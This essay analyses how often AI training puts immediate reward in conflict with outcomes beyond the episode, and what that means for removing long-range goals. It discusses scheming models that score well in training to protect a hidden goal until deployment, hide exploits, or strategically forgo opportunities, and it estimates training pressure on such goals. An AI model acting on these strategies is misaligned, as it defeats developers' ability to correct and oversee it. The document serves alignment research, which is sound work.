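# How often AI training data sets reward now against outcomes later

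## What counts as a conflict between reward now and outcomes later

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by changing its weights little by little until its outputs improve by some measure. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward, each shift of the weights is a training update, and each recorded attempt is a rollout.

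A reward can depend only on what has happened by the time someone computes it. If a model writes a program and a grader tests it the same day, an outage the program causes months later has no effect on that update. The episode is roughly the period in which events can affect the update.

Training might still produce a model that cares about later outcomes. Such a model could score well throughout training, then pursue a goal its developers didn't want once it is in use. Whether training removes such a goal depends partly on how often pursuing it lowers the model's reward.

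### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which the developer gives reward. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time in which consequences actually affect the training update. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update could have responded to anything after the run ended.

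The period a developer calls an episode often matches the true episode, the period over which training pushes the agent to maximize reward, because developers tend to reset the environment when they give the reward. But the two can differ. Carlsmith imagines a game in which an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the developer calls each day an episode, whether training pushes the agent to give the points depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that plain policy-gradient methods teach the agent to take the 1 point, because the update credits today's action with today's reward and doesn't credit the earlier behaviour that gave the agent a richer starting position. If an algorithm did reward giving, the true episode would be longer than a day.

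The updates don't mark the boundaries either. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's infrastructure for running training tasks, mentions rollouts that stop and resume across updates, so one attempt can span several versions of the model.

A judge may reward a response today because the judge expects it to do good next year. Carlsmith excludes this from the definition, which counts only sensitivity that arises through consequences that actually occurred before the update. The exclusion matters because forecasts can still teach a model to aim far ahead. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how models might come to care about more than the current episode, describes a programmer who scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will bring. A model that gets good at matching those guesses may end up planning for long-run growth,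 even though every reward arrives promptly.

In the stricter, more useful sense, an episode is the span of time in which consequences can affect the training update. A later outcome is anything that happens after the episode ends and cannot affect the episode's reward. A beyond-episode goal gives weight to later outcomes.

A goal can be limited to the episode without referring to episodes. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what happens as a result. He also points out that a model may not measure time in calendar units. It might learn to finish within a budget of keystrokes or simulated steps, which wouldn't determine whether it cares about what happens next month. He takes this as a reason to expect beyond-episode goals somewhat more, since an episode is a unit of calendar time that the model may never have had to think about.

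### Why the frequency matters

Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins and reward it for the coins it gathers in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get coins in the next ten minutes". It might also learn "get coins over all time". If nothing the model does in those ten minutes affects how many coins it can have later, both goals recommend the same actions and earn the same reward, and the reward gives the updates no ground for preferring one to the other. Carlsmith offers this as one way a long-range goal could form and survive: there were few chances to trade coins now for coins later. (Another is that the model did not yet know that other episodes existed.)

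The general problem also occurs in experiments that don't involve time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of to seek the coin. Training never penalized this because the coin was never anywhere else.

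When pursuing a later outcome means giving up reward now, training can discourage it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. The letter earns no reward, and the training update pushes against whatever produced it. Developers can also deliberately offer models the chance to give up reward now for a later outcome, and train them not to take it.

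How much these conflicts matter depends on where a model's goals start out. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that reinforcement learning might run over "a week or a month at most", so the default prediction is a model that seeks a high score within that span. He finds longer-range goals plausible but doesn't expect them. Carlsmith gives the case that goals have no time limits by default and that adding one takes extra work. Knowing how often training sets reward against later outcomes would not settle which view is right, but it would show how much the disagreement matters. Training can correct a bad starting point if these conflicts are common, but the starting point matters a great deal if they hardly ever occur.

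### Conflict and delay

A conflict occurs when the action that earns the most reward in the episode differs from the one that best serves a given later outcome. The conflict rate for a given goal is the share of training units (decisions, episodes or updates) that contain a conflict.

A delay alone is not a conflict, though the two are easy to confuse. The difference is clear in the earlier ten-minute coin task if the model has time for only one of the actions below.

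| Action | Coins in minute 1 | Coins in minute 9 | Coins after the episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up loose coins | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dig up a buried chest | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plant a coin tree | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Without the tree, digging means giving up three coins in the first minute for ten in the ninth. This takes patience, but the ten coins arrive before the episode ends and count in full. A model that wants coins within the episode and one that wants coins over all time both dig, so there is no conflict, and training encourages patience. When the tree is added, the first model still digs because that earns the most reward, but the second plants because that yields the most coins later.

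Harmless delays in reward are common in current training. *SERO* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to carry out long tasks, describes the standard setup, in which an attempt is a sequence of states, actions and rewards with one total return, and rewards in long tasks are often sparse or late. That makes it hard to tell which action deserved the credit, but it does not create a conflict between reward within the episode and outcomes after it. Completing a two-hundred-step task therefore does not show that a model's choices are influenced by anything after the last step.

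Nor is there a conflict where the later outcome comes free. If the model could dig up the chest and still have time to plant the tree, it would collect its ten coins either way, and the reward would contain no trace of the planting. (Thought and action spent on the tree may still cost a little reward, even where nobody has posed a choice between now and later.)

### From a conflict to a penalty

People tend to conflate whether a conflict exists, whether the model acts on it, and whether the update then penalizes that action. A conflict can exist without the model acting on it, and the model can act on it without the update penalizing the action.

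A model with a beyond-episode goal can face a conflict and still take the rewarded action. If the tree yielded five coins instead of a hundred, a model that wanted coins over all time would dig up the chest, because the chest holds ten. The model may also miss the opportunity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes training as a process in which patterns of computation gain or lose influence through the behaviour they cause. Some motivations are always present but seldom affect behaviour. For instance, a model might always want to pass faulty tests, but this would change its behaviour only in tasks that contain them, so training could select for or against the motivation only in those tasks.

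A model may also decline the trade for a more worrying reason. Carlsmith notes that a model that understands it is in training, and how training works, might refuse strategically because it sees that planting the tree now would lead to an update against wanting trees. Training could then contain many conflicts and still put little pressure on the goal, so the conflict rate is most informative about models that do not yet reason this way.

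When a model diverts effort from its task to a later outcome, whether training penalizes it depends on the grading and the algorithm. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes training on software repositories in which hidden tests give a reward of pass or fail. An agent that diverts effort is more likely to fail, but any attempt that still passes loses no reward. NVIDIA also uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with one another, in groups of sixteen during the model's main stage of reinforcement learning. If all sixteen make the same sacrifice and score alike, the comparison penalizes none of them.

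NVIDIA also excludes from the update any repository attempt that hits the turn limit or times out, because the final reward can misjudge a trajectory. The precaution is sensible, but it also means that training would neither reward nor correct an agent that used all its turns on something other than the task.

### One coding task, three goals

How often reward now conflicts with outcomes later depends on the goal as well as the task, as a single coding episode can show.

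*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the systems that supply training environments, describes the steps of such an episode. The agent receives an issue (a bug report or change request), a code repository frozen at a particular point in its history, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment where it can run commands and edit files. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests that produce the reward. The trainer then releases the environments.

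Suppose first that the model cares about the later welfare of the person who filed the issue. Most of the time there is no conflict, since a correct fix serves that person and passes the tests. But a careful engineer might also spend time on a related bug that no test covers, or refuse to reproduce a behaviour that a test requires and users will regret, and then the person's interests and the reward diverge. Usually nobody is waiting for the patch, so it has no real later effects. The training update depends on what the model does, however, so a model that believes the user is real and gives up reward for that user's sake still loses the reward. For a goal like this, a count of conflicts therefore has to include the later outcomes that the task appears to offer.

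If the model's goal is instead reward in future episodes, the user no longer matters, only whether anything the model does in this sandbox can raise a later score. Files it leaves behind can't do that if the trainer discards them. It would then have to influence later scores through the developers or the training update, for example by hiding an exploit so that nobody removes it. Woodruff and Mallen, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, judge that a model has more incentive to act on this goal during training than on a random long-term aim.

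The random long-term aim might be to have as many paperclips as possible in the next century. A model with that aim can do almost nothing to further it from inside an isolated repository. Developers close off some of the remaining routes for their own reasons. NVIDIA, for example, blocks remote version-control commands and downloads from GitHub so that the agent cannot copy the official solution. The conflict rate for paperclips in such a task must therefore be close to zero. This isn't reassuring, because if the model understands its position, the best way to get more paperclips may be to score well, keep its goal intact and wait for deployment. In that case, the patch that earns the most reward now is also the best one for paperclips later.

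A claim such as "one episode in a thousand contains a conflict" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the goal.

### Four kinds of training

The opportunities for conflict also vary with the kind of training, and current models go through several kinds. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, went through all four relevant kinds.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. NVIDIA's model processed 20 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing documents. The documents are fixed, so a prediction about one sentence cannot change the next one.

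In training on preference comparisons, a person or another model judges which of two responses is better, and developers turn these judgements into reward. NVIDIA, for example, trained a separate reward model to compare pairs of responses given the conversation so far. Such a judge cannot observe what a response will lead to next month, so it can only guess.

Automatically graded maths and coding tasks use what researchers call verifiable reward, where a program compares the answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. Each problem is usually independent of the next.

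In agentic environments, the model takes many actions with tools in a real or simulated system. NVIDIA's repository tasks allow up to 200 turns, some of its terminal tasks run for as long as an hour, and its office tasks end in a spreadsheet or a report. The model can alter files and processes in these environments, so it has more ways to affect what happens later than it does when solving a maths problem.

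No one appears to have published a direct count of how often conflicts arise in any of the four. The form of a training method shows what the reward can depend on, but not what a model will attempt. Data and rollouts show which opportunities came up and which ones models took. To learn whether the frequency of conflicts changes the goal a model ends up with, researchers have to run experiments that vary how often training offers a trade between reward now and outcomes later, then test what the model pursues.

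Outsiders have the least information about data and rollouts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced models, and even less about systems that companies use only internally. NVIDIA is a partial exception. It has released training data and reinforcement learning environments along with the model, so an outside researcher could at least begin a count.

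## How the frequency of conflicts turns into training pressure

We can work out in theory what a count of conflicts would imply before anyone makes one. Training pressure is the average push of the updates towards or away from a pattern of behaviour. For a beyond-episode goal, it depends on how often the goal changes what the model does and how much reward the model loses with each change. Even a rough estimate is enough to test two claims that are usually made without numbers: that rare conflicts don't affect beyond-episode goals, and that these goals waste effort and so lose reward even without conflicts.

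### Selection among patterns of reasoning

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among patterns of computation. The outcome depends both on the reward that a pattern's behaviour earns and on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes a pattern likely, including habits left over from pretraining and how simple the pattern is to represent. They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on the starting belief as well as the evidence. A pattern that earns slightly less than the maximum reward can therefore survive if it was common to begin with and training stops before removing it.

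*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models part of this with equations. The author divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward on a task is the average over both kinds, weighted by how common each is. Training makes reward-seeking reasoning more common if rollouts with it earn more than the others, and less common if they earn less. The model also gets better at each kind of rollout with practice, and learning on one task can carry over to others. In the author's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training tasks have to be before it becomes dominant. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that there are only two kinds of rollout, and proposes checking them on small language models first.

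In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that when training can only change how often a model uses each of several fixed patterns, the share of every pattern that earns less reward than the best one eventually shrinks to zero. They then built a small language model that answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the rest. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

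Alice's refusals had not reduced reward, because training contained no B questions. This is the extreme case of the worry about rare conflicts. If a flaw never lowers reward in training, a pattern with that flaw can go from half of all answers to nearly all of them. The labels and names are artificial, so the experiment shows that selection can work this way in a language model, but not that it usually does.

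### A formula for the pressure

The same reasoning gives a simple illustration for beyond-episode goals. Suppose each rollout follows either a beyond-episode pattern or one that cares only about the episode, and that the two are equally good at the task itself. Three quantities then set the difference in reward:

- *p* is the share of episodes in which the beyond-episode pattern acts on a conflict.
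- *D* is the average reward it loses when it does.
- *c* is the effort cost, the reward it loses in every episode because it spends thought or action on later outcomes.

On average, a rollout that follows the beyond-episode pattern earns *pD* + *c* less than one that doesn't. In the simplest model of selection, which biologists call the replicator equation, this difference sets the speed of the decline:

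fall in log-odds per update = *k* × (*pD* + *c*)

The odds are the beyond-episode pattern's share of rollouts divided by the other pattern's share, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a share of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. The learning scale *k* stands for how far a given difference in reward moves the model in one update. With *k* set to 1, the formula gives these times for the pattern to fall from 50% of rollouts to 1%:

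| Episodes in which the pattern acts on a conflict (*p*) | Reward lost each time (*D*) | Effort cost (*c*) | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | 184 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 9,190 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 3,060 |
| None | – | 0.001 | 4,600 |
| None | – | 0 | Never |

The ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers, because nobody knows the right value of *k* for a real model. Acting on conflicts fifty times as often makes the goal disappear fifty times as fast, and a tiny penalty in every episode can matter more than a large one that applies rarely. With *D* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.001, the two penalties contribute equally when *p* is 0.2%.

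*p* can be lower than the conflict rate because a model may not act on every conflict. If a model acts on one conflict in ten, a conflict rate of 1% gives a *p* of 0.1%.

Luck also matters when the difference in reward is this small. Suppose a group of sixteen rollouts contains eight of each pattern, and every rollout has about an even chance of passing the task's tests. The average rewards of the two halves will typically differ by about 0.25 through luck alone, while conflicts at *p* = 0.1% contribute a difference of 0.0005. Averaging over more groups shrinks the noise, but it would take about 250,000 groups to bring it down to the size of the conflicts' effect, or about 100 at *p* = 5%. Until then, chance can push the pattern's share either way. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 essay from the research group Geodesic, shows this in simulation. When two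 options earned the same reward, runs with an identical start came to favour different ones, depending on what the model happened to sample early on.

### Rare conflicts and wasted effort

If *c* is zero, the formula supports the view that rare conflicts leave long-range goals mostly alone, at least for a while. A goal of collecting coins over all time could survive this way in the earlier example. Carlsmith replies that such goals will often lose reward even without conflicts designed to expose them, because the model wastes effort on consequences that the updates aren't sensitive to. (He makes an exception for goals that lead the model to perform well in training for strategic reasons.) The table shows how large this effect could be. Raising *c* to 0.001 to account for wasted effort cuts the time from 9,190 updates to about 3,060, and would eventually remove the goal even with no conflicts.

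The argument therefore depends on whether the effort penalty is anywhere near 0.001. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation for a model that does reason strategically. If the model can take up to 10,000 sequential computing steps per input, and needs at least ten of them to get from "I want this later outcome" to "I should do well in training", it spends about 0.1% of its computation on something other than the task. He calls the estimate very initial and hazy, and notes that a model with memory might not have to repeat the reasoning each time.

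But losing 0.1% of computation may lower reward by much less than 0.1%. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small reasoning model to choose between answering quickly, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. On a set of competition maths problems, its average response shrank by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. If accuracy fell in proportion to length, losing 0.1% of the reasoning would lower reward by about 0.000034, roughly a thirtieth of the figure in the table. Removing the goal at *p* = 0.1% would then take about 8,600 updates, only slightly fewer than 9,190. This estimate is rough because their model had learned which reasoning it could do without, and the lost steps might matter more on a problem at the edge of a model's ability. Still, it suggests that wasted thought lowers reward very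 little when the reward depends only on the final answer.

Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He accepts that differences as small as 0.1% of computation could easily be noise compared with the effects of how much space a model has for its reasoning or when the developer stops training. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers a model that begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming and then gets about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Its author gives a 75% chance that training would fail to remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty for long responses. This is a forecast rather than a result, but it directly challenges the idea that training will remove wasteful reasoning on its own.

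### How strongly length penalties bite

A length penalty could make wasted effort lose more reward, because it penalizes unnecessary reasoning even when the answer is correct. The size of this effect depends on how the penalty is designed.

Some length penalties don't affect most responses. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes the training of a reasoning model, explains that the standard length penalty starts only when a response comes close to the maximum length. A model that finishes well before that point can think about distant outcomes without being penalized. *Apriel-Reasoner* also weakens the penalty for correct answers to hard problems. If a quarter of the attempts at a problem succeed, an overlong correct answer gets a quarter of the usual penalty. A model is also likely to write the most on hard problems, which gives it the most room to think about something else.

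Other length penalties apply at every length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a method that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 minus a penalty that grows with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same problem. At the paper's strongest setting, an answer of average length earns 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.27. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the average length, an answer 0.1% longer than average loses about 0.001, the same as the effort cost in the table. Carlsmith's reply holds up well under a penalty this strong. Halving the setting halves the cost, and the cost is zero in ordinary training with verifiable rewards.

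Kassenaar and colleagues' design includes both extremes. In their brief mode, the reward for a correct answer starts at 1.2 and decays to 1.0 by 3,000 tokens, so near the start, about fourteen extra tokens (perhaps ten words) lower the reward by 0.001. In the long mode, a correct answer earns 1.0 at any length, so extra thought lowers the reward only if it leads to a mistake.

Developers also have reasons not to push too hard for shorter responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a fixed limit on length made models worse at difficult problems, and that training collapsed under one penalty published by another developer. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises the separate possibility that models learn to write less just because training gives them a short context window, which makes it unclear how much of the shortening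 in earlier work came from the penalties.

Some evidence bears on whether training removes thoughts that aren't about the task itself. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that during some capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their environments were scored and overseen. Any pressure for brevity was too weak to prevent this. But reasoning about scoring may help a model score well, so its growth doesn't show that unrewarded thoughts about later outcomes would survive training.

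### When every attempt behaves alike

A conflict affects the goal only if some attempts at the task take the long-range option and others don't. This follows from how GRPO makes the comparison described earlier. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and the difference, the attempt's advantage, determines whether the update makes that behaviour more or less likely. When every attempt makes the same sacrifice, every advantage is zero, and the update contains no information about what the model should have done instead. (If the attempts get different scores for some other reason, the model learns about that reason.)

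If 1% of attempts take the long-range option, a group of 16 contains both behaviours about 15% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. The same percentages apply if 99% of attempts take it. If one task in a thousand offers a conflict, a direct comparison between taking the reward and giving it up appears in only about one in 6,700 groups of 16, or about one in 2,100 groups of 64. The larger groups are not much more efficient, though, because each uses four times as many attempts. Four groups of 16 on similar tasks have the same 47% chance of including at least one comparison.

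Many groups can lack a useful comparison even when the behaviour in question isn't rare. *EASE-KV* (2026) measured this while training a policy to allocate memory for a language model. Rewards differed enough to be informative in only 53.0% of the groups, and this share rose to 73.6% when the researchers added a more detailed reward. The setting is narrow, but the result shows that a training run can contain far fewer useful comparisons than its number of episodes suggests.

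Because training needs variation, the formula also underestimates how many updates it takes to remove a goal that has already become rare. In Geodesic's equations, the push on an option is its advantage multiplied by the probability that the model samples it. A long-range pattern that appears in 1% of rollouts therefore declines about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. If the formula gives the right speed at 50% and the decline then slows in this way, the fall to 1% at *p* = 0.1% takes about 54,000 updates instead of 9,190.

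Kassenaar and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to keep all three modes of reasoning in use. A mode that earns slightly more reward is sampled more often and so reinforced more, until the alternatives disappear. Once every attempt uses the same mode, subtracting the average reward across attempts cancels any reward due to the mode itself. They had to add a separate correction to keep the alternatives in use. If a long-range habit became universal on some type of task, ordinary training could fail to remove it for the same reason, however much reward the model was losing. Older methods that compare each attempt with a predicted reward don't entirely avoid this, because they also can't reinforce an alternative that the model never tries.

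Another feature of standard GRPO has the opposite effect. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which makes small differences count as much as large ones. If fifteen correct answers each earn 1 and a sixteenth correct answer earns 0.999 because of a length penalty, the sixteenth has an advantage of about −3.9, the same as if it had been wrong and earned nothing. Kassenaar and colleagues removed this step because it diverted training towards tiny savings in length. With the step in place, a little effort spent on a beyond-episode goal could sometimes be penalized as heavily as a wrong answer. In practice, correct answers to the same problem differ in length for many reasons, so a few wasted words would usually be negligible next to the other differences.

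### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a goal as a single quantity that competes with one alternative. But early in training, a goal may mostly compete with patterns that fail the task. A beyond-episode pattern that usually succeeds will then gain influence, even though an episode-limited one would earn slightly more. In an example from Geodesic, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to make honest attempts and switches to the hack only after much more training. A long-range goal could likewise spread for a time before the small pressure against it had a visible effect.

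The formula also doesn't account for learning on one task affecting behaviour on another. If a model that learns not to plant coin trees also stops making long-range sacrifices in coding tasks, a handful of conflicts could have a much wider effect than *p* implies. If it learns only not to plant coin trees, the goal survives in other tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues found a wide effect in a model with twenty patterns, each of which answered questions with three of six labels and refused the rest. Training on three labels selected the one pattern that answered all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero. But they had built the model so that behaviour on different labels came in fixed bundles. It is unknown whether long-range goals are bundled across tasks in this way, and a small *p* is much more reassuring if they are.

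The largest omission is the strategic model described earlier, which holds back to protect its goal. Its *p* is zero, so only the effort term remains, though that term might well be larger for such a model. Carlsmith points out that the model has to keep checking whether an opportunity is real or a trap, which could take a lot of thought if developers set traps often. He also wonders whether a model that does its task only as a means to something else would do it less well, as a person who stacks bricks only for the eventual pay might do worse than one who loves stacking bricks, but he puts little weight on this.

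Woodruff and Mallen, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, give rough odds for near-future models that seek reward for its own sake. They put 55% on models that care only about reward in the current episode, 25% on models that want reward beyond it and hold back to protect that goal, and 20% on models that want it and don't hold back. They think the last kind could survive because current training seems to put little pressure on it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a process that could work against a hidden goal even when the goal makes no difference to reward. A model that only ever pursues reward in training might gradually lose the unused machinery that would have led it to do otherwise, and end up wanting reward for its own sake.

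## Pretraining text: what prediction on fixed documents can penalize

At each point in a pretraining document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Each update changes the weights to reduce the average loss.

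The documents are fixed, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the rest of the text or any other document. If the next word of a story is "rain" and the model predicts "sun", its loss is higher than if it had predicted "rain", but it still predicts the following word from the true text, which contains "rain". No prediction can plant a coin tree or increase the number of paperclips in the next century, so the conflict rate per prediction is zero for goals like these.

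Pretraining can still penalize a model for wasting capacity if the waste makes its predictions worse. It is more sensitive to this waste than a pass-or-fail test, because every token contributes to the loss and even a slightly worse prediction raises it slightly.

### Possible exceptions

A prediction does have one lasting effect, its contribution to the weight update. *Non-myopia stories* points out that a system that cares what happens after an update could act through that update. A model might predict badly on purpose to steer its own weights, which would create a real conflict between reward now and outcomes later, because the bad prediction raises the loss. But one prediction has very little effect on an update. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) used about 400,000 tokens per update in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, and commercial developers can use many more.

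Pretraining would also correct deliberate mistakes more directly than GRPO could, because the document supplies the correct token. The update raises that token's probability even if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The essay describes another exception, in which the trainer chooses later documents according to how well the model is doing. A model could then predict badly early on to get easier documents later. Most of the benefit would come after the update that penalizes the bad predictions, so this is also a conflict between reward now and outcomes later. Monea and colleagues gave all their models the same data in the same order, so this could not happen in their experiments. A developer who watched the loss and adjusted the data mixture by hand would create a slower version of the same opportunity.

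Predictions can also affect what they predict. A forecast of a bank run may cause one, so a system rewarded for accurate forecasts has a reason to influence events. But a prediction can't change a document that already exists.

Text that a model writes after its release is different, because some of it ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models. A model could influence its successors this way. But its own pretraining is over by then, and the successor's loss never changes the earlier model's weights, so pretraining neither rewards nor penalizes the attempt. For the successor, the text is as fixed as any other document. (Developers who deliberately train one model on another's outputs create further routes between episodes.)

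### Preparing for later words

Within a document, a language model trades off predicting the next word against predicting later ones. Most language models are transformers, which compute numbers called hidden states at each token and can use them at later tokens through a mechanism called attention. The computation at one token can therefore help predict the next word or a word forty places further on, but the model can do only a limited amount of computation at each token.

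Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, worked out how to measure this trade-off. The total loss on a document is the sum of the losses at each position, which we can write as ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. The model uses the same weights everywhere, but it helps to imagine a separate copy, θᵢ, at each position *i*. The gradient, which tells the trainer how to change the weights, is then a sum of many terms:

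gradient = sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all positions *i* and all *j* ≥ *i*

Each term describes how the computation at position *i* affects the loss at position *j*. The diagonal terms (*j* = *i*) train the model to predict the next token, and the off-diagonal terms (*j* > *i*) train it to compute things that will reduce the loss at later positions. There are no terms with *j* < *i*, because a computation can't affect an earlier prediction.

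The grid stops at the end of the training sequence, so in pretraining the sequence is the equivalent of an episode. Sequence lengths vary a lot. Wu and colleagues used 64 tokens in their main experiments, and Monea and colleagues used 4,096. Developers often pack several short documents into one sequence, so the loss on one document could affect the computation on the document before it. Monea and colleagues prevented this by blocking attention between documents.

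When a model stores information that turns out to be useful later, the off-diagonal terms may not be the reason. A model reading a detective story might work out who had a motive while predicting a trivial word such as "the", because the answer will help a few pages later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Or it might work out the motive because that helps predict the current word, and later positions then reuse the result. They call this breadcrumbs.

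To tell the two apart, they trained some models without the off-diagonal terms. They call this myopic training. A myopic model can still look back at its earlier hidden states, but no update adjusts an earlier computation for the benefit of a later one. They then defined two quantities:

- The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an ordinary model can reach. It measures how much deliberate preparation helps overall.
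- The local myopia bonus measures how much an ordinary model sacrifices. The researchers freeze the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and train a second model to use them while predicting only the next token. The bonus is the amount by which the second model's loss is lower.

Both are necessary because the gap could be small even if the model made large sacrifices, as long as the later benefits were only slightly larger.

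### When preparation rarely pays

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which they could control how often preparation was useful. At each position, the model receives a random number *x* and a switch *z*. The switch is usually off, and then the correct answer is *x*. With probability *p* it is on, and then the answer is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten positions. A small model can't easily compute ten sines at once. It does much better if it computes and stores one sine at every position, although that sine never helps with the answer at its own position.

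The table shows the average loss divided by *p*, which makes the rows comparable. Guessing zero for every sum would give 1.26.

| How often the switch is on (*p*) | Chance that a stored sine is never used | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

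At *p* = 1%, nine out of ten stored sines were useless, yet the ordinary model still learned to prepare, and its loss was more than 90% lower than the loss from guessing. The myopic model barely improved on guessing. The researchers also found the sine of the current number in the first layer's hidden states in the ordinary models, where a model using this strategy would store it.

So training can teach a model to prepare for a benefit that seldom comes, provided the benefit falls within the sequence. But training covered 30 million sequences of 64 positions, so even at *p* = 1% the switch was on about 19 million times. Preparing also interfered little with the model's other work, which was usually no harder than copying a number. And the gradient linked each benefit to the exact computation that would have helped. Reinforcement learning often has only one score for a long attempt, so it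 could take far longer to learn a tradeoff that comes up in 1% of episodes.

### Ordinary language

Natural text gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million short passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (uses the ordinary model's earlier hidden states) | 3.26 |
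| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one did. The local bonus is only 0.02, or about 2% more probability. Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. Most of what GPT-2 stored for later was therefore breadcrumbs. The myopic model was better at the start of a passage, where there were few earlier tokens to use, but soon became worse than the ordinary model.

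Preparation mattered more in arithmetic. When the researchers padded numbers with extra zeros, an ordinary model seemed to use the extra positions to work ahead, and its accuracy on multiplication rose. The padding reduced the myopic model's accuracy, from 39% to 5% on products of two five-digit numbers.

Preparing for later tokens also mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the gap between them grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation learned then. That makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues also found that, in one Pythia model, the part of the gradient for the next token was larger throughout training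 than the part for later tokens.

### What later research adds

More recent experiments confirm that there is a trade-off, but estimates of its size differ. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap six times as large as GPT-2's. The texts, models and methods were different. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the part of the attention mechanism that reads earlier hidden states, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked more of that signal, which probably explains some of the difference. The myopic models learned grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, but seemed to lack more complex information, such as how far into the story a passage was.

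Rofin and colleagues identified another reason why models compute things they don't need, which they call circuit sharing. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, a computation that is useful at one position also tends to happen where it is useless. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, circuit sharing helped the model keep track of squares that had no bearing on the next move. The model represented those squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but the next-move part of the gradient had no clear effect on their representations in either direction. This suggests that pretraining can leave a useless computation in place for a long time if the same weights are useful elsewhere.

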